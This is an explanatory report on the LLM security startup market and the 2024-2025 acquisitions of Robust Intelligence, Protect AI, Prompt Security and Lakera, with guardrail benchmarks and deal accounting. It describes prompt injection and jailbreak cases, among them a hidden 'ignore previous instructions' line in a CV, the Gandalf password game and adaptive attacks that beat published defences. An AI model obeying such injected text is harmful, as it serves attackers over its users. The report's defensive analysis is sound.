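# Lakera and its rivals: how established security firms bought up LLM security startups in 2024 and 2025

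## What LLM security startups sell and who the main ones were

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since late 2022, companies have built LLMs into customer service chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that read email or update records. These applications can leak private data or carry out a stranger's instructions, and startups began selling protection against both. Five of the best known were Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Lakera and Prompt Security. Between August 2024 and September 2025, larger security companies agreed to buy all of them except HiddenLayer, which stayed independent.

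### Why a firewall is not enough

A conventional firewall filters network traffic, mostly by its source and connection type. A web application firewall also checks the contents of requests for known patterns of malicious code. An attack on an LLM application can get past both because it may consist of ordinary sentences typed into a chat box that the company has opened to the public.

An application usually assembles its prompt from the developer's instructions (the "system prompt"), any documents fetched for the task, and the user's question. According to Lakera's product material, all of this reaches the model as a single block of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has compared attacks that exploit this, known as prompt injection, with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised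 queries, which fix in advance which part is command and which is data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that LLMs offer no such separation because they only predict the next piece of text from the text so far, so developers can reduce the problem but may never remove it.

Prompt injection is text, typed by a user or hidden in a document the model reads, that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. A firewall would not block the CV, because it arrives in the normal way.

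The harm an injection can do depends on what the application can reach. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, singles out applications that can access private data, are exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, since an attacker can use them to steal the data. Willison also describes a mild, accidental injection. A demonstration chatbot fetched a piece of software's release notes, which contained a sample command telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and it answered a question about the meaning of life in that character.

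A jailbreak instead targets the model's safety training. If a developer trains a model never to swear and a user gets it to curse by asking it to play a pirate, the user has jailbroken it. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, uses it only for cases where an application combines its developer's trusted text with untrusted text from someone else.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters to anyone buying a filter, because a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a dangerous recipe and still pass an email that tells an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. The email contains no forbidden wording. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guardrails designed against jailbreaks, provides some evidence of this problem. It tested the LLM-based ones on 203 injection samples and found their ability to filter them "modest at best".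 Vendors and standards bodies have not kept the terms separate, however. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and had moved to a broader definition by 2025, according to SC Media. Lakera's list of prompt injection attacks includes jailbreaks.

OWASP's August 2026 ranking put prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop these attacks. That may be right, but the record would also be consistent with practitioners somewhat overrating the risk.

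### Four kinds of product

Model scanning comes earliest in the life of an application. A scanner checks a model file for malicious code or tampering before anyone loads it. This matters because companies often download models made by others, and some file formats can carry code that runs on loading. Protect AI's Guardian scans both a company's own models and those it gets from outside. HiddenLayer also checks the software packages that a model depends on, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). Scanners don't examine conversations, so they don't protect a model against prompt injection.

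AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, before or after release, to find its weaknesses. The tester sends hostile prompts and inspects the replies. Much of this is now automatic. Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with an automated method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, that can jailbreak models such as GPT-4 within minutes. Red teaming covers only the attacks tried on the version tested, and it does not monitor live traffic.

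Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Willison reports on *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against fixed attack prompts and against attacks that a program could revise after each failure. Against a Protect AI detector, the fixed prompts succeeded 15% of the time and the adaptive ones 90%. Human attackers in a contest with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund got through every defence. A buyer who sees only results from fixed prompts will think a product much safer than it is.

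Those results are directly relevant to runtime guardrails, the filters that check an LLM's inputs and outputs while it is in use and block or flag suspect ones. Lakera Guard is typical. Check Point, the Israeli security company that agreed to buy Lakera, now documents the product as AI Guardrails. The application sends text to the guardrail, which returns a result of flagged or not flagged. The customer decides how to respond, and may block the text, ask the user to confirm, or only log the event. According to the *Policies* page of Check Point's documentation, customers can screen users' prompts, the model's replies and, for agents, both the calls they make to other software and the text that comes back.

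A guardrail can check only the text it receives. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway that can route LLM traffic through Lakera's filter, does not forward the contents of tool calls (an agent's requests to other software), so a reply containing only tool calls is not scanned. This gap matters because agents act through tool calls. David C points out a second limit, that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and advises buyers to beware of any product that is claimed to "stop" prompt injection.

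AI usage monitoring tracks which AI tools a company's employees use and what data they send to them. Prompt Security built much of its business on this monitoring. Calcalist's *SentinelOne buys two-year-old GenAI cyber startup Prompt for $250M* describes a product that watches employees' use of AI through browsers and code assistants, and checks prompts and responses for sensitive data. In the typical case, an employee pastes a customer list into a public chatbot, and no attacker is involved. Monitoring covers only the devices and accounts a company manages, so it misses the same paste made on a personal phone. It also does not by itself protect a chatbot that the company offers to customers.

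### False alarms

Guardrails miss some attacks and also raise false positives, which are harmless inputs flagged as attacks. Because attacks are rare, false positives can easily outnumber the attacks that guardrails catch.

As an illustration, an application might receive 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. If its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, it will catch 950 attacks, miss 50, and raise 9,990 false alarms from the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alerts will be real attacks.

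The table shows what happens if the vendor improves one number at a time.

| Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Catching more attacks is valuable, since 10 now get through each day instead of 50. But it does almost nothing to reduce the number of alerts people have to read or the number of customers' harmless questions the application refuses, because those depend mostly on the false positive rate.

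The assumed 1% is realistic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested one set of harmless prompts and measured false-positive rates from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. Rates are higher when harmless text looks like an attack. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that its full set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents, mostly ones containing instruction-like language, such as technical manuals. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Granite flagged under 2% of prompts with one such word and more than 10% of those with three, while two other guardrails flagged none. Such test sets are deliberately difficult and overstate the everyday rate, but a software company whose customers constantly write about system commands may see similar rates.

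Check Point lets customers choose among four sensitivity levels, from "Lenient", which produces very few false positives, to "Paranoid", which misses very few attacks. Paranoid is the default, and Check Point tells customers in its documentation to configure their own policies if they want to avoid a high false positive rate. A quoted false positive rate therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the share of attacks caught at the same setting.

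Lakera (2025) called false positives a "credibility killer" and reported rates as low as 0.1–0.2% after tuning its detectors to a customer's data. Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications*, a sales page, advertises 0.16%. At that rate, false alarms in the example above would fall to about 1,600 a day, and 37% of alerts would be real. These false positive rates are Lakera's own figures, and a new customer should probably not expect them before tuning.

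Vendors also compete on training data, because detectors learn from examples. Lakera had an unusual source in Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk an LLM past its defences. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the company's claim that it was adding more than 100,000 entries a day to its attack database, some of them from the game. Fortune (2024) gave a lower figure, tens of thousands of "uniquely new attacks every day". Purushotham (2025), in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, credited this data with making Lakera a leader in its category, though he had an interest in the claim as head of Citi Ventures, a Lakera investor. But a game supplies mainly attacks. To learn what harmless prompts look like at a bank or a software firm, a vendor needs traffic from customers of that kind, so vendors that already have many such customers have an advantage.

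### The five startups

At least three of the five began with something other than LLMs. Harvard academics founded Robust Intelligence in 2019, according to its investor Sequoia Capital. Its original "AI Firewall" protected predictive models, such as those banks use to spot fraud, from faulty input. The company described fraud models whose results changed completely depending on whether one field was in capitals. Shulman (2021), in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*, lists funding rounds of $3 million, $11 million and $30 million.

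Protect AI was founded in 2022, according to GeekWire. That December, it launched its first product, NB Defense, with $13.5 million in seed funding. Its investor boldstart ventures explains that NB Defense looked for vulnerabilities in Jupyter notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and share code. Less than two years after the launch, the company had five products and had bought four smaller businesses.

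Lakera also started as a testing company and added guardrails later. Citi Ventures' *Securing Gen AI* dates its founding to 2021, and Plushcap's *Lakera Wins the "Startups" Category at the DEKRA Award 2021*, a summary of a company post, describes a platform for finding the conditions under which an AI system fails. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that in July 2024 Lakera still sold MLTest, a tool for testing computer vision models, alongside Guard. Of the five startups, only Prompt Security, founded in August 2023, started after ChatGPT had made LLMs a mass product.

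| Company | Founded | Base | First product | Raised before sale | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | 2019 | San Francisco | AI Firewall for predictive models | $44 million | Sequoia Capital; Robust Intelligence; Shulman |
| Protect AI | 2022 | Seattle | NB Defense, a notebook scanner | $108.5 million | Protect AI; boldstart ventures; GeekWire |
| HiddenLayer | 2022 | Austin | Unconfirmed; by 2026 it sold scanning, red teaming and runtime protection | $56 million (before September 2026; not sold) | SiliconANGLE |
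| Lakera | 2021 | Zurich, later also San Francisco | Platform for testing AI systems | $30 million | Citi Ventures; SiliconANGLE; Plushcap |
| Prompt Security | 2023 | Israel | Monitoring of staff AI use, with filtering for in-house applications | $23 million | Calcalist |

The companies started from these different points but all came to protect models in use. Lakera had Guard, Protect AI had an LLM security tool called Layer, and HiddenLayer monitored live systems for prompt injection and attempts to steal a model. Robust Intelligence had its firewall, and Prompt Security filtered prompts and responses in applications its customers had built. Robust Intelligence, HiddenLayer and Protect AI also offered red teaming. Protect AI acquired an automated red-teaming tool, SydeBox, in 2024.

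The startups overlapped less in model scanning and in monitoring employees' use of AI. Model scanning was a main product for Protect AI and HiddenLayer, whose customers often trained or adapted their own models. Lakera's flagship product dealt with prompts and replies, and could work with any model, including OpenAI models whose files the customer never held. Prompt Security differed most from the others, because much of what it sold was useful even to a company that had never built an AI application and only wanted to know what its employees were typing into other companies' applications.

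## Three purchases before Lakera: Robust Intelligence, Protect AI and Prompt Security

In the about 13 months before Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, three other security companies bought rivals of Lakera. Cisco, best known for network equipment, announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024. Palo Alto Networks, which built its business on firewalls, agreed to buy Protect AI in April 2025. SentinelOne, which sells software that protects laptops and servers, agreed to buy Prompt Security in August 2025.

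None of the three buyers announced a price, but two later recorded one in their accounts. Palo Alto Networks recorded slightly less for Protect AI than the press reported, and SentinelOne recorded much less for Prompt Security.

### Cisco and Robust Intelligence

Robust Intelligence sold software that tested models for weaknesses before release and filtered their inputs and outputs afterwards. Cisco already owned a stake through its investment arm, so it had probably seen more of the business than an outside bidder could. Cisco (2024) announced that it would build the startup's checks into its own security and networking products. A customer whose traffic already passes through Cisco equipment could then screen what its staff and applications exchange with AI models, without fitting a separate filter to each application. Cisco promised "unparalleled visibility into all of a customer's AI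 traffic", but this can apply only to traffic that crosses Cisco's equipment or services.

Cisco's blog gives 24 September 2024 as the completion date, but a later Cisco page puts it in October. The September date is probably right, since Cisco posted it as a dated update to the original announcement.

The price Cisco paid is less certain. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a September 2025 post by the research firm's analyst Jeff Pollard, estimates it at about $500 million, and the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist gives the same figure. Neither gives a source for the figure, so both may be relying on the same one. If it is about right, Cisco paid roughly 11 times the $44 million that Robust Intelligence had raised.

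Cisco launched AI Defense, which is built around Robust Intelligence's technology, in January 2025, less than four months after the deal closed. That April, Cisco (2025) added checks on model files. These would block malicious files on the network before they reached the customer, whereas a company that runs its own scanner is protected only if its staff remember to use it. The checks would also flag models from suppliers the customer had prohibited and block those whose licences posed a legal risk. A network vendor can offer such blocking much more easily than a startup can.

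Cisco (2026) described its February 2026 update to AI Defense as the biggest since the product's launch. The update included an inventory of the AI components a customer uses, red teaming that adapts its attacks over several turns of a conversation, and guardrails that inspect how agents use tools. Cisco cautioned that some features announced that day were still in development. Its announcements show that it kept investing in the product, but they don't show how many customers pay for it.

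Some of Robust Intelligence's staff went to Foundation AI, a team that Cisco introduced in April 2025 and described as experts who had joined through the acquisition. The team's first release was an open-source reasoning model meant to help security staff with their work. This differs from Robust Intelligence's earlier work and from AI Defense, which protects the models that a customer builds or uses.

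### Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI

Protect AI's main product scanned model files, and the company also sold red teaming and a runtime guardrail. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its purchase of Protect AI on 28 April 2025, the same day it launched Prisma AIRS, a suite of tools for protecting AI systems. Palo Alto Networks already had some AI security products, and said that Protect AI's products and staff would let it complete the suite faster.

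The deal closed on 22 July. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that day that the combined suite would cover model scanning, red teaming, runtime protection, security for agents, and "posture management", which means checking that AI systems are safely configured. Leidos, a technology contractor and early Protect AI customer, welcomed the prospect of getting all this from a single vendor. Leidos was a partner of both companies, so its praise is weak evidence of what other customers thought.

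Calcalist reported a price of $700 million and Forrester $650 million. Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, records $634.5 million, made up of $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in replacement share awards. This figure is the purchase consideration, the acquisition price recorded in the buyer's accounts.

The share awards probably explain much of the disagreement. When a buyer takes over a startup, it often replaces employees' equity with awards of its own shares, which they receive over several years if they stay. The buyer counts the part they had earned before the deal as price, and records the rest as pay for future work, an expense spread over those years. Palo Alto Networks issued $106.5 million of these awards and counted $27.1 million of them in the price. Adding the other $79.4 million to the price gives about $714 million,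 close to the figure in the press.

A stricter measure is the cash paid minus the $50.5 million in cash that Protect AI held at the time of the sale, which the buyer acquired with the company. This net cash consideration was $556.9 million. All three figures for the deal, $557 million, $635 million and $714 million, are correct, but they measure different things. The price of Talon, a maker of secure web browsers, also depends on what is counted. When Palo Alto Networks bought it in 2023, it recorded a price of $458.6 million, which left out another $90 million of share awards.

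Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became vice president of product for Prisma AIRS, and Palo Alto Networks expected the other founders and employees to join too. Neither of Palo Alto Networks' announcements mentioned Protect AI's open-source tools or its bug bounty, which paid outside researchers for reporting flaws in AI software, so people who relied on them had no promise that the company would maintain them.

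Prisma AIRS has sold well. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call*, held on 1 September 2026, chief executive Nikesh Arora told investors that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions, within four quarters of general availability. None of the company's earlier products had grown as fast. It had more than 800 customers, which suggests an average of around $125,000 a year each. But it still made up only about 1% of the $9.1 billion in ARR that the company reported for its newer security products.

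It is hard to say how much credit Protect AI deserves for this. Prisma AIRS launched before the purchase closed, included Palo Alto Networks' own technology from the start, and has since gained features from other sources. It also benefits from a very large sales force. Arora described a $53 million deal in which a payments company standardised its network security on Palo Alto Networks and also committed several million dollars to Prisma AIRS. Protect AI is unlikely to have been able to make that sale by itself. The revenue is good evidence that large companies will buy AI security from a vendor they already use, but much weaker evidence that they wanted Protect AI's products in particular.

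### SentinelOne and Prompt Security

Prompt Security's monitoring of employees' AI use fitted closely with SentinelOne's existing software, which runs on employees' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Prompt Security's software could add a record of employees' AI use and block risky prompts before they left the computer.

When SentinelOne announced the deal on 5 August 2025, it also highlighted a newer part of the product, a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The gateway sits between a customer's applications and more than 13,000 known MCP servers and intercepts each call and response, which gave SentinelOne a way to monitor agents as well as people.

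The deal closed a month later, on 5 September. Calcalist had put the price at about $250 million, but SentinelOne recorded a purchase consideration of $159.3 million. The table breaks down the two recorded prices.

| $ million | Protect AI | Prompt Security |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 607.4 | 133.6 |
| Shares and options counted in the price | 27.1 | 18.1 |
| Held back to cover possible claims | none recorded | 7.6 |
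| **Purchase consideration** | **634.5** | **159.3** |
| Price in press and analyst reports | 650–700 | about 250 |
| Value given to the acquired technology | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Period over which the buyer writes it off | 5 years | 2 years |

Retention pay is again the most likely reason for the gap of about $91 million. Calcalist's *M&A spotlight shifts to Lasso, Aim, and Pillar* reported that Prompt's 50 employees would receive SentinelOne stock as a retention package, and that stock would largely fall outside the recorded price. When SentinelOne bought PingSafe, a cloud security startup, in 2024, the recorded price of $83.0 million left out another $46.9 million of shares and options that depended on staff staying. The same ratio would put the full cost of Prompt at $249 million, almost exactly the reported figure.

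That match may be a coincidence. In the eight weeks after the deal closed, SentinelOne recorded $1.4 million of share-based pay connected with Prompt, or about $9 million a year. If that continued for four years, the period SentinelOne used for PingSafe, it would come to about $36 million and bring the total to roughly $195 million. Later share grants, or payments that depend on sales targets, could make up the difference between that total and $250 million. The $250 million figure may also have been too high.

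The two-year write-off is unusual. A company writes off technology over the period in which it expects to benefit from it, and SentinelOne chose five years for Observo, a data startup it bought in the same month. SentinelOne apparently expected to replace or rewrite most of Prompt's code by late 2027, which would not be surprising because the AI tools the product dealt with were changing every few months. Still, the short period suggests that SentinelOne was paying mainly for something other than the existing software.

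SentinelOne also paid little for Prompt's existing customers, whom it valued at $1.6 million. In *Prompt Security + SentinelOne*, Prompt's chief executive, Golan (2025), wrote that the company served dozens of enterprises and had reached a "multi-million-dollar" annual recurring revenue. Calcalist wrote that Israeli startups of this kind typically had revenue below $10 million. If that was true of Prompt, SentinelOne paid at least 16 times its annual revenue, even at the lower, recorded price.

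Golan promised customers that Prompt was "not going anywhere" and would continue as an independent AI security platform. The promise has held in part. By December 2025 SentinelOne had launched a set of AI security products powered by Prompt, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne Plunges 8% After Q3 FY26 Earnings Report* (2025). But Prompt has kept its own website, under the name "Prompt Security from SentinelOne", and has released new tools there, including one that tracks where a company's staff are running OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in 2026.

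Calcalist's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* covers the quarter that ended in July 2026. SentinelOne's chief executive, Tomer Weingarten, said that annual recurring revenue (ARR) from AI security had tripled in a year, that Prompt was the company's fastest-growing platform offering, and that Bell Canada had chosen Prompt to secure its network.

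The tripling is hard to interpret because SentinelOne's AI security category also includes Purple AI, an assistant that helps security analysts investigate threats but does not protect a customer's own AI systems. SentinelOne did not report Prompt's ARR separately, and a young product can triple from a very low base. Weingarten expected the category to pass $100 million eventually, so it had not yet reached that level. SentinelOne's total ARR reached $1.28 billion in the following quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne Q3 2027* (2026), so AI security probably made up less than 8% of it.

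SentinelOne announced in May 2026 that it would cut about 8% of its workforce. Calcalist describes the cuts as part of a wider efficiency drive and does not link them to Prompt, which SentinelOne continued to treat as an area for investment.

### Why the buyers bought and the founders sold

All three buyers had the engineers and money to develop AI security products themselves. Forrester argues that they bought startups instead to gain talent, reach the market faster and keep up with competitors. The startups had researchers with doctorates and some early customers among the largest American companies. Forrester's most important reason is that no major vendor wanted to be the only one with nothing to say about AI security.

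The buyers moved quickly. Cisco launched AI Defense within four months of closing its deal, and SentinelOne had products based on Prompt within about three. Forrester had expected these startups to be easier to absorb than most because they were small and had few products, most of which were designed to connect with other software.

The buyers' accounts offer some support for the idea that they were after people. Palo Alto Networks assigned only 11% of Protect AI's price to technology, compared with between 14% and 29% for three other startups it bought in 2022 and 2023. SentinelOne assigned 13% of Prompt Security's. Apart from cash the startups held, nearly all the rest was goodwill, which both buyers attributed mainly to the workforce and the expected benefits of combining the businesses. But goodwill is what remains of the price after the buyer has valued everything it can identify, so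 a buyer that overpaid for fear of being left behind would record it the same way.

Forrester cites an unstable economy, pressure on security budgets, and protectionist policies as reasons for founders to sell. Governments increasingly want suppliers to store data or employ staff locally. A company with 50 employees cannot do that in every country, while a large vendor often already does.

Calcalist gives a different explanation, that there were too many similar startups. Many appeared in Israel in 2023, each with a few dozen staff and one or two rounds of funding. A vendor that had bought one would be unlikely to want another, so each sale left fewer possible buyers for the rest. Large technology companies could also release competing products at any time. Some founders were nonetheless reluctant to sell so early, and Prompt's founders denied rumours of a sale before SentinelOne confirmed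 it.

The shrinking pool of buyers seems to explain the timing of Prompt's sale better than the rules on local data and staffing, which would have been a burden in any year. It explains Robust Intelligence's sale less well, because that company sold before the rush began, to a buyer that already owned part of it.

Forrester counts eight vendors that spent more than $2 billion on AI security startups in 18 months. Its list includes the three deals here and Tenable's purchase of Apex Security for about $105 million. The prices it lists add up to between $2.5 billion and $2.6 billion, and using the recorded prices for Protect AI and Prompt lowers that by about $106 million. Both totals are above $2 billion, though a fifth of the money is the unconfirmed $500 million for Robust Intelligence. The eight deals took place within about 13 months rather than 18, starting with Cisco's, and several,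 including Lakera's, came in September 2025.

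## Lakera and its sale to Check Point

Check Point, best known for its firewalls, announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera. SentinelOne had announced its purchase of Prompt Security six weeks earlier. Lakera and its investors had long argued that its online game, Gandalf, gave it better attack data than its competitors. Independent tests give this argument some support, since Lakera's filter usually caught more attacks than the rivals tested beside it. But in the newest test, the filter also flagged far more harmless prompts than Lakera advertises.

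### Guard, Red and Gandalf

Lakera sold two main products, Lakera Red for red teaming and Lakera Guard, a runtime guardrail. According to *Lakera Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's developer documentation, developers can send Guard a single message or a whole conversation. Guard checks for prompt injection, jailbreaks, unsuitable content and personal data. It can also return a separate result for each detector, so an application can treat a stray phone number differently from an attempted attack.

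In Gandalf, players try to make an LLM reveal a secret password it is guarding. Check Point (2025) said the game had collected more than 80 million attack patterns.

The game is useful for training a detector because its software labels the data automatically. Normally a person has to read each prompt and decide whether it is an attack. Gandalf's software has the password, so it can record whether the player extracted it. Lakera's paper *Gandalf the Red* (2025) explains that the labels depend on whether the player succeeded, not on what the player intended.

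Lakera can then pick out the prompts that beat a particular defence, which a detector most needs to learn. Its engineers can mix these with harmless text, train the detector to tell the two apart, and test it on examples they held back. If they then add a stronger defence to the game, players will look for ways around it, and their successful attempts become new training data. The labels are less useful for failed messages, which include both clumsy attacks and idle chat.

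A competitor could build a similar game fairly quickly, but it could not easily attract as many players. Lakera had started when talking a chatbot into misbehaving was still a novelty. Paying testers to make millions of attempts instead would be expensive. Purushotham, whose firm had invested in Lakera, called the result an "early, and substantial, data moat".

Lakera's data advantage has limits, however. Lakera published a large set of Gandalf attacks with its paper, so competitors can train on those, though not on everything Lakera has collected. Players of the original game also all want a password, while someone who hides an instruction in an email may want an agent to forward a file or change a record, and may word the attack quite differently. Lakera has since added a version of the game about agents, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, which should help with this.

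In *Gandalf the Red*, Lakera's researchers recommend restricting what an application can be used for, combining several defences, and using defences that adapt to attacks. They did not consider a better detector sufficient on its own. They also argue that a fair evaluation must count the harm a defence does to ordinary users as well as the attacks it stops.

### Lakera's own benchmark

Lakera's main evidence that Guard outperformed its competitors came from the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), a benchmark it built and ran itself. According to Lakera, the first version contained 3,007 English inputs. The attacks came from public collections and Lakera's own database, including some from Gandalf. The harmless inputs were real chat messages, public documents, and "hard negatives", innocent texts worded like attacks.

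Lakera's *PINT Benchmark* lists these scores:

| Tool | PINT score | Date of test |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 98.1% | June 2024 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 92.8% | February 2025 |
| Protect AI's prompt injection detector, version 2 | 91.6% | June 2024 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 90.4% | July 2024 |

If the score is roughly the share of inputs a tool judged correctly, Protect AI's detector made more than four times as many mistakes as Guard. But that detector was a model anyone could download, not Protect AI's commercial product.

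Lakera kept the dataset private to stop developers from tuning their detectors to it. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* argued that developers had already done this with every public benchmark, so a detector could score 99% on one and still work badly in practice. Lakera also promised never to train Guard directly on PINT's inputs.

These precautions are sensible but don't make the comparison neutral. Some of the test attacks came from the same database that presumably supplied Guard's training data, which would give Guard an advantage even if no prompt appeared in both. Outsiders cannot inspect the inputs to check. A single score does not show whether a tool's mistakes were missed attacks or false alarms. The scores for Guard and Protect AI are from June 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the versions on sale now perform.

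### Independent tests

Two independent teams have compared Guard with a Protect AI tool on prompt injection. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh searched for products in August 2024 and found 13, nine of them proprietary. Many of the proprietary vendors, including Robust Intelligence and Prompt Security, offered no trial. Palit and Woods wrote or generated 500 prompts, about three-quarters of them malicious, and ran them first alone and then with the application's system prompt attached. They also used a public set of 662 prompts from deepset, an AI company.

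The newer test is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark developed with the French research centre CeSIA. It was first published in June 2026 and has since been revised. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers. For prompt injection, it uses the same deepset prompts and another public set, Malignant, which has 1,566 prompts.

The table compares Guard with LLM Guard, Protect AI's open-source filter.

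| Test | Lakera Guard: attacks caught | Lakera Guard: harmless prompts flagged | LLM Guard: attacks caught | LLM Guard: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palit and Woods, own prompts alone | 50% | 6% | 60% | 12% |
| Palit and Woods, own prompts with system prompt | 71% | 14% | 56% | 36% |
| Palit and Woods, deepset prompts | 71% | 0.7% | 41% | 1.0% |
| Waibl and colleagues, deepset prompts | 92% | 16% | 40% | 0.8% |
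| Waibl and colleagues, Malignant prompts | 99.5% | 13% | 85% | 0.3% |

Guard caught more attacks than LLM Guard in four of the five comparisons. It also did better than the filter from CalypsoAI, another startup, which caught 30% to 44% of attacks in the Edinburgh tests. These results are consistent with Gandalf's data being valuable, but other differences between a commercial service and a free library could also explain them. Neither team tested Protect AI's commercial product.

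The deepset results are the most informative because both teams used the same prompts. In the earlier test, Lakera Guard caught about 186 of the 263 attacks and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 399 harmless prompts. In the later test, it caught 241 attacks but flagged 64 harmless prompts. LLM Guard's results hardly changed, so differences in how the teams ran the tests probably don't explain the shift. More likely, Lakera Guard was running at a stricter setting in the later test. Waibl and colleagues used its default policy, and Check Point's default is the strictest sensitivity level.

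Check Point advertised detection rates above 98% and false positives below 0.5% when it announced the purchase. Guard came close to each figure in the independent tests, but never to both at once. It caught 99.5% of the Malignant attacks while flagging 13% of the harmless prompts. When it flagged only 0.7% of harmless prompts, it missed 29% of attacks. At the 13% rate, an application that receives a million harmless prompts a day would have about 130,000 false alarms.

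Better results seem possible, at least on these prompts. PIGuard, a free detector, caught an average of 92% of attacks across the two public sets while flagging only 0.3% of harmless prompts. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because its developers could have trained it on similar public data, a problem Lakera designed PINT to avoid.

CeSIA has also tested how well filters detect requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making a bomb. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports tests from January and February 2025 that used 990 plainly worded prompts (a third harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful) and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Half of each system's score was for leaving harmless prompts alone, and the other half was for catching harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak.

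Lakera Guard scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for LLM Guard and 0.93 for GPT-4. The team gave GPT-4 no special training and told it to answer 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the team had also used it to help label the prompts. Lakera Guard caught about 67% of the direct requests and 78% of the jailbreaks, though the paper's summary table appears to have these two columns swapped. LLM Guard caught 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the direct requests, which suggests that it was recognising the typical wording of jailbreaks rather than the harm in the request.

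By the 2026 test, Guard was catching 95% of jailbreaks, more than any other system. It caught 83% of jailbreaks translated into less common languages, such as Zulu, while the median for the five specialised detectors was 17%. This is some support for the claim that Guard works in more than 100 languages.

But it also flagged 82% of harmless requests that the testers had dressed up as jailbreaks. Many companies would be happy to block a customer who wraps a request for a recipe in a jailbreak. It is more worrying that Guard flagged 20% of 300 ordinary, plainly harmless requests. None of the other 23 systems in that part of the test flagged more than 2.3%.

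These results suggest that Gandalf gave Lakera an advantage in recognising attacks, but not in recognising harmless prompts. It is unclear how much of the false alarm problem comes from the default setting, since neither CeSIA test compared Guard's sensitivity levels. Waibl and colleagues also did not test agents, attacks spread over several messages, or real customer traffic.

### What Check Point paid

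Check Point looked at more than 20 AI security startups before it chose Lakera, according to Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*. Lakera then employed about 70 people in Zurich and San Francisco. Check Point already sold a service called GenAI Protect and tools that stop staff from leaking data. It bought Lakera to protect AI applications themselves, including the documents they retrieve and the outside tools they connect to.

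Check Point also planned to make Lakera's Zurich headquarters the base of a global centre for AI security research, alongside its existing development centre in Tel Aviv.

The companies did not announce a price. Calcalist reported an estimate of $300 million without giving a source. Check Point (2026) stated in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 that it had completed the purchase that quarter for "approximately $190 million net cash consideration". That is roughly six times the $30 million Lakera had raised, and about 7% of Check Point's revenue for the year.

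Both figures may be right. As with Protect AI, the net cash figure leaves out the startup's own cash, any payment in shares, and retention pay. It would normally also leave out money Check Point had agreed to pay later, for example if Lakera met sales targets.

Lakera's own cash can probably account for only a small part of the $110 million gap, as the company had raised just $30 million and had been spending it since 2021. Most of the rest would have to be shares, later payments or retention pay. That would not be unusual, since the cash SentinelOne paid for Prompt Security was only a little over half the reported price, compared with 63% for Lakera.

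The $190 million is the firmest number available, but the full cost may have been considerably higher. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Check Point's goodwill and other intangible assets rose by $221 million during 2025. That figure does not establish the cost of Lakera, because it covers the whole company, comes after write-offs on older purchases, and would not include retention pay.

### Other purchases in the same weeks

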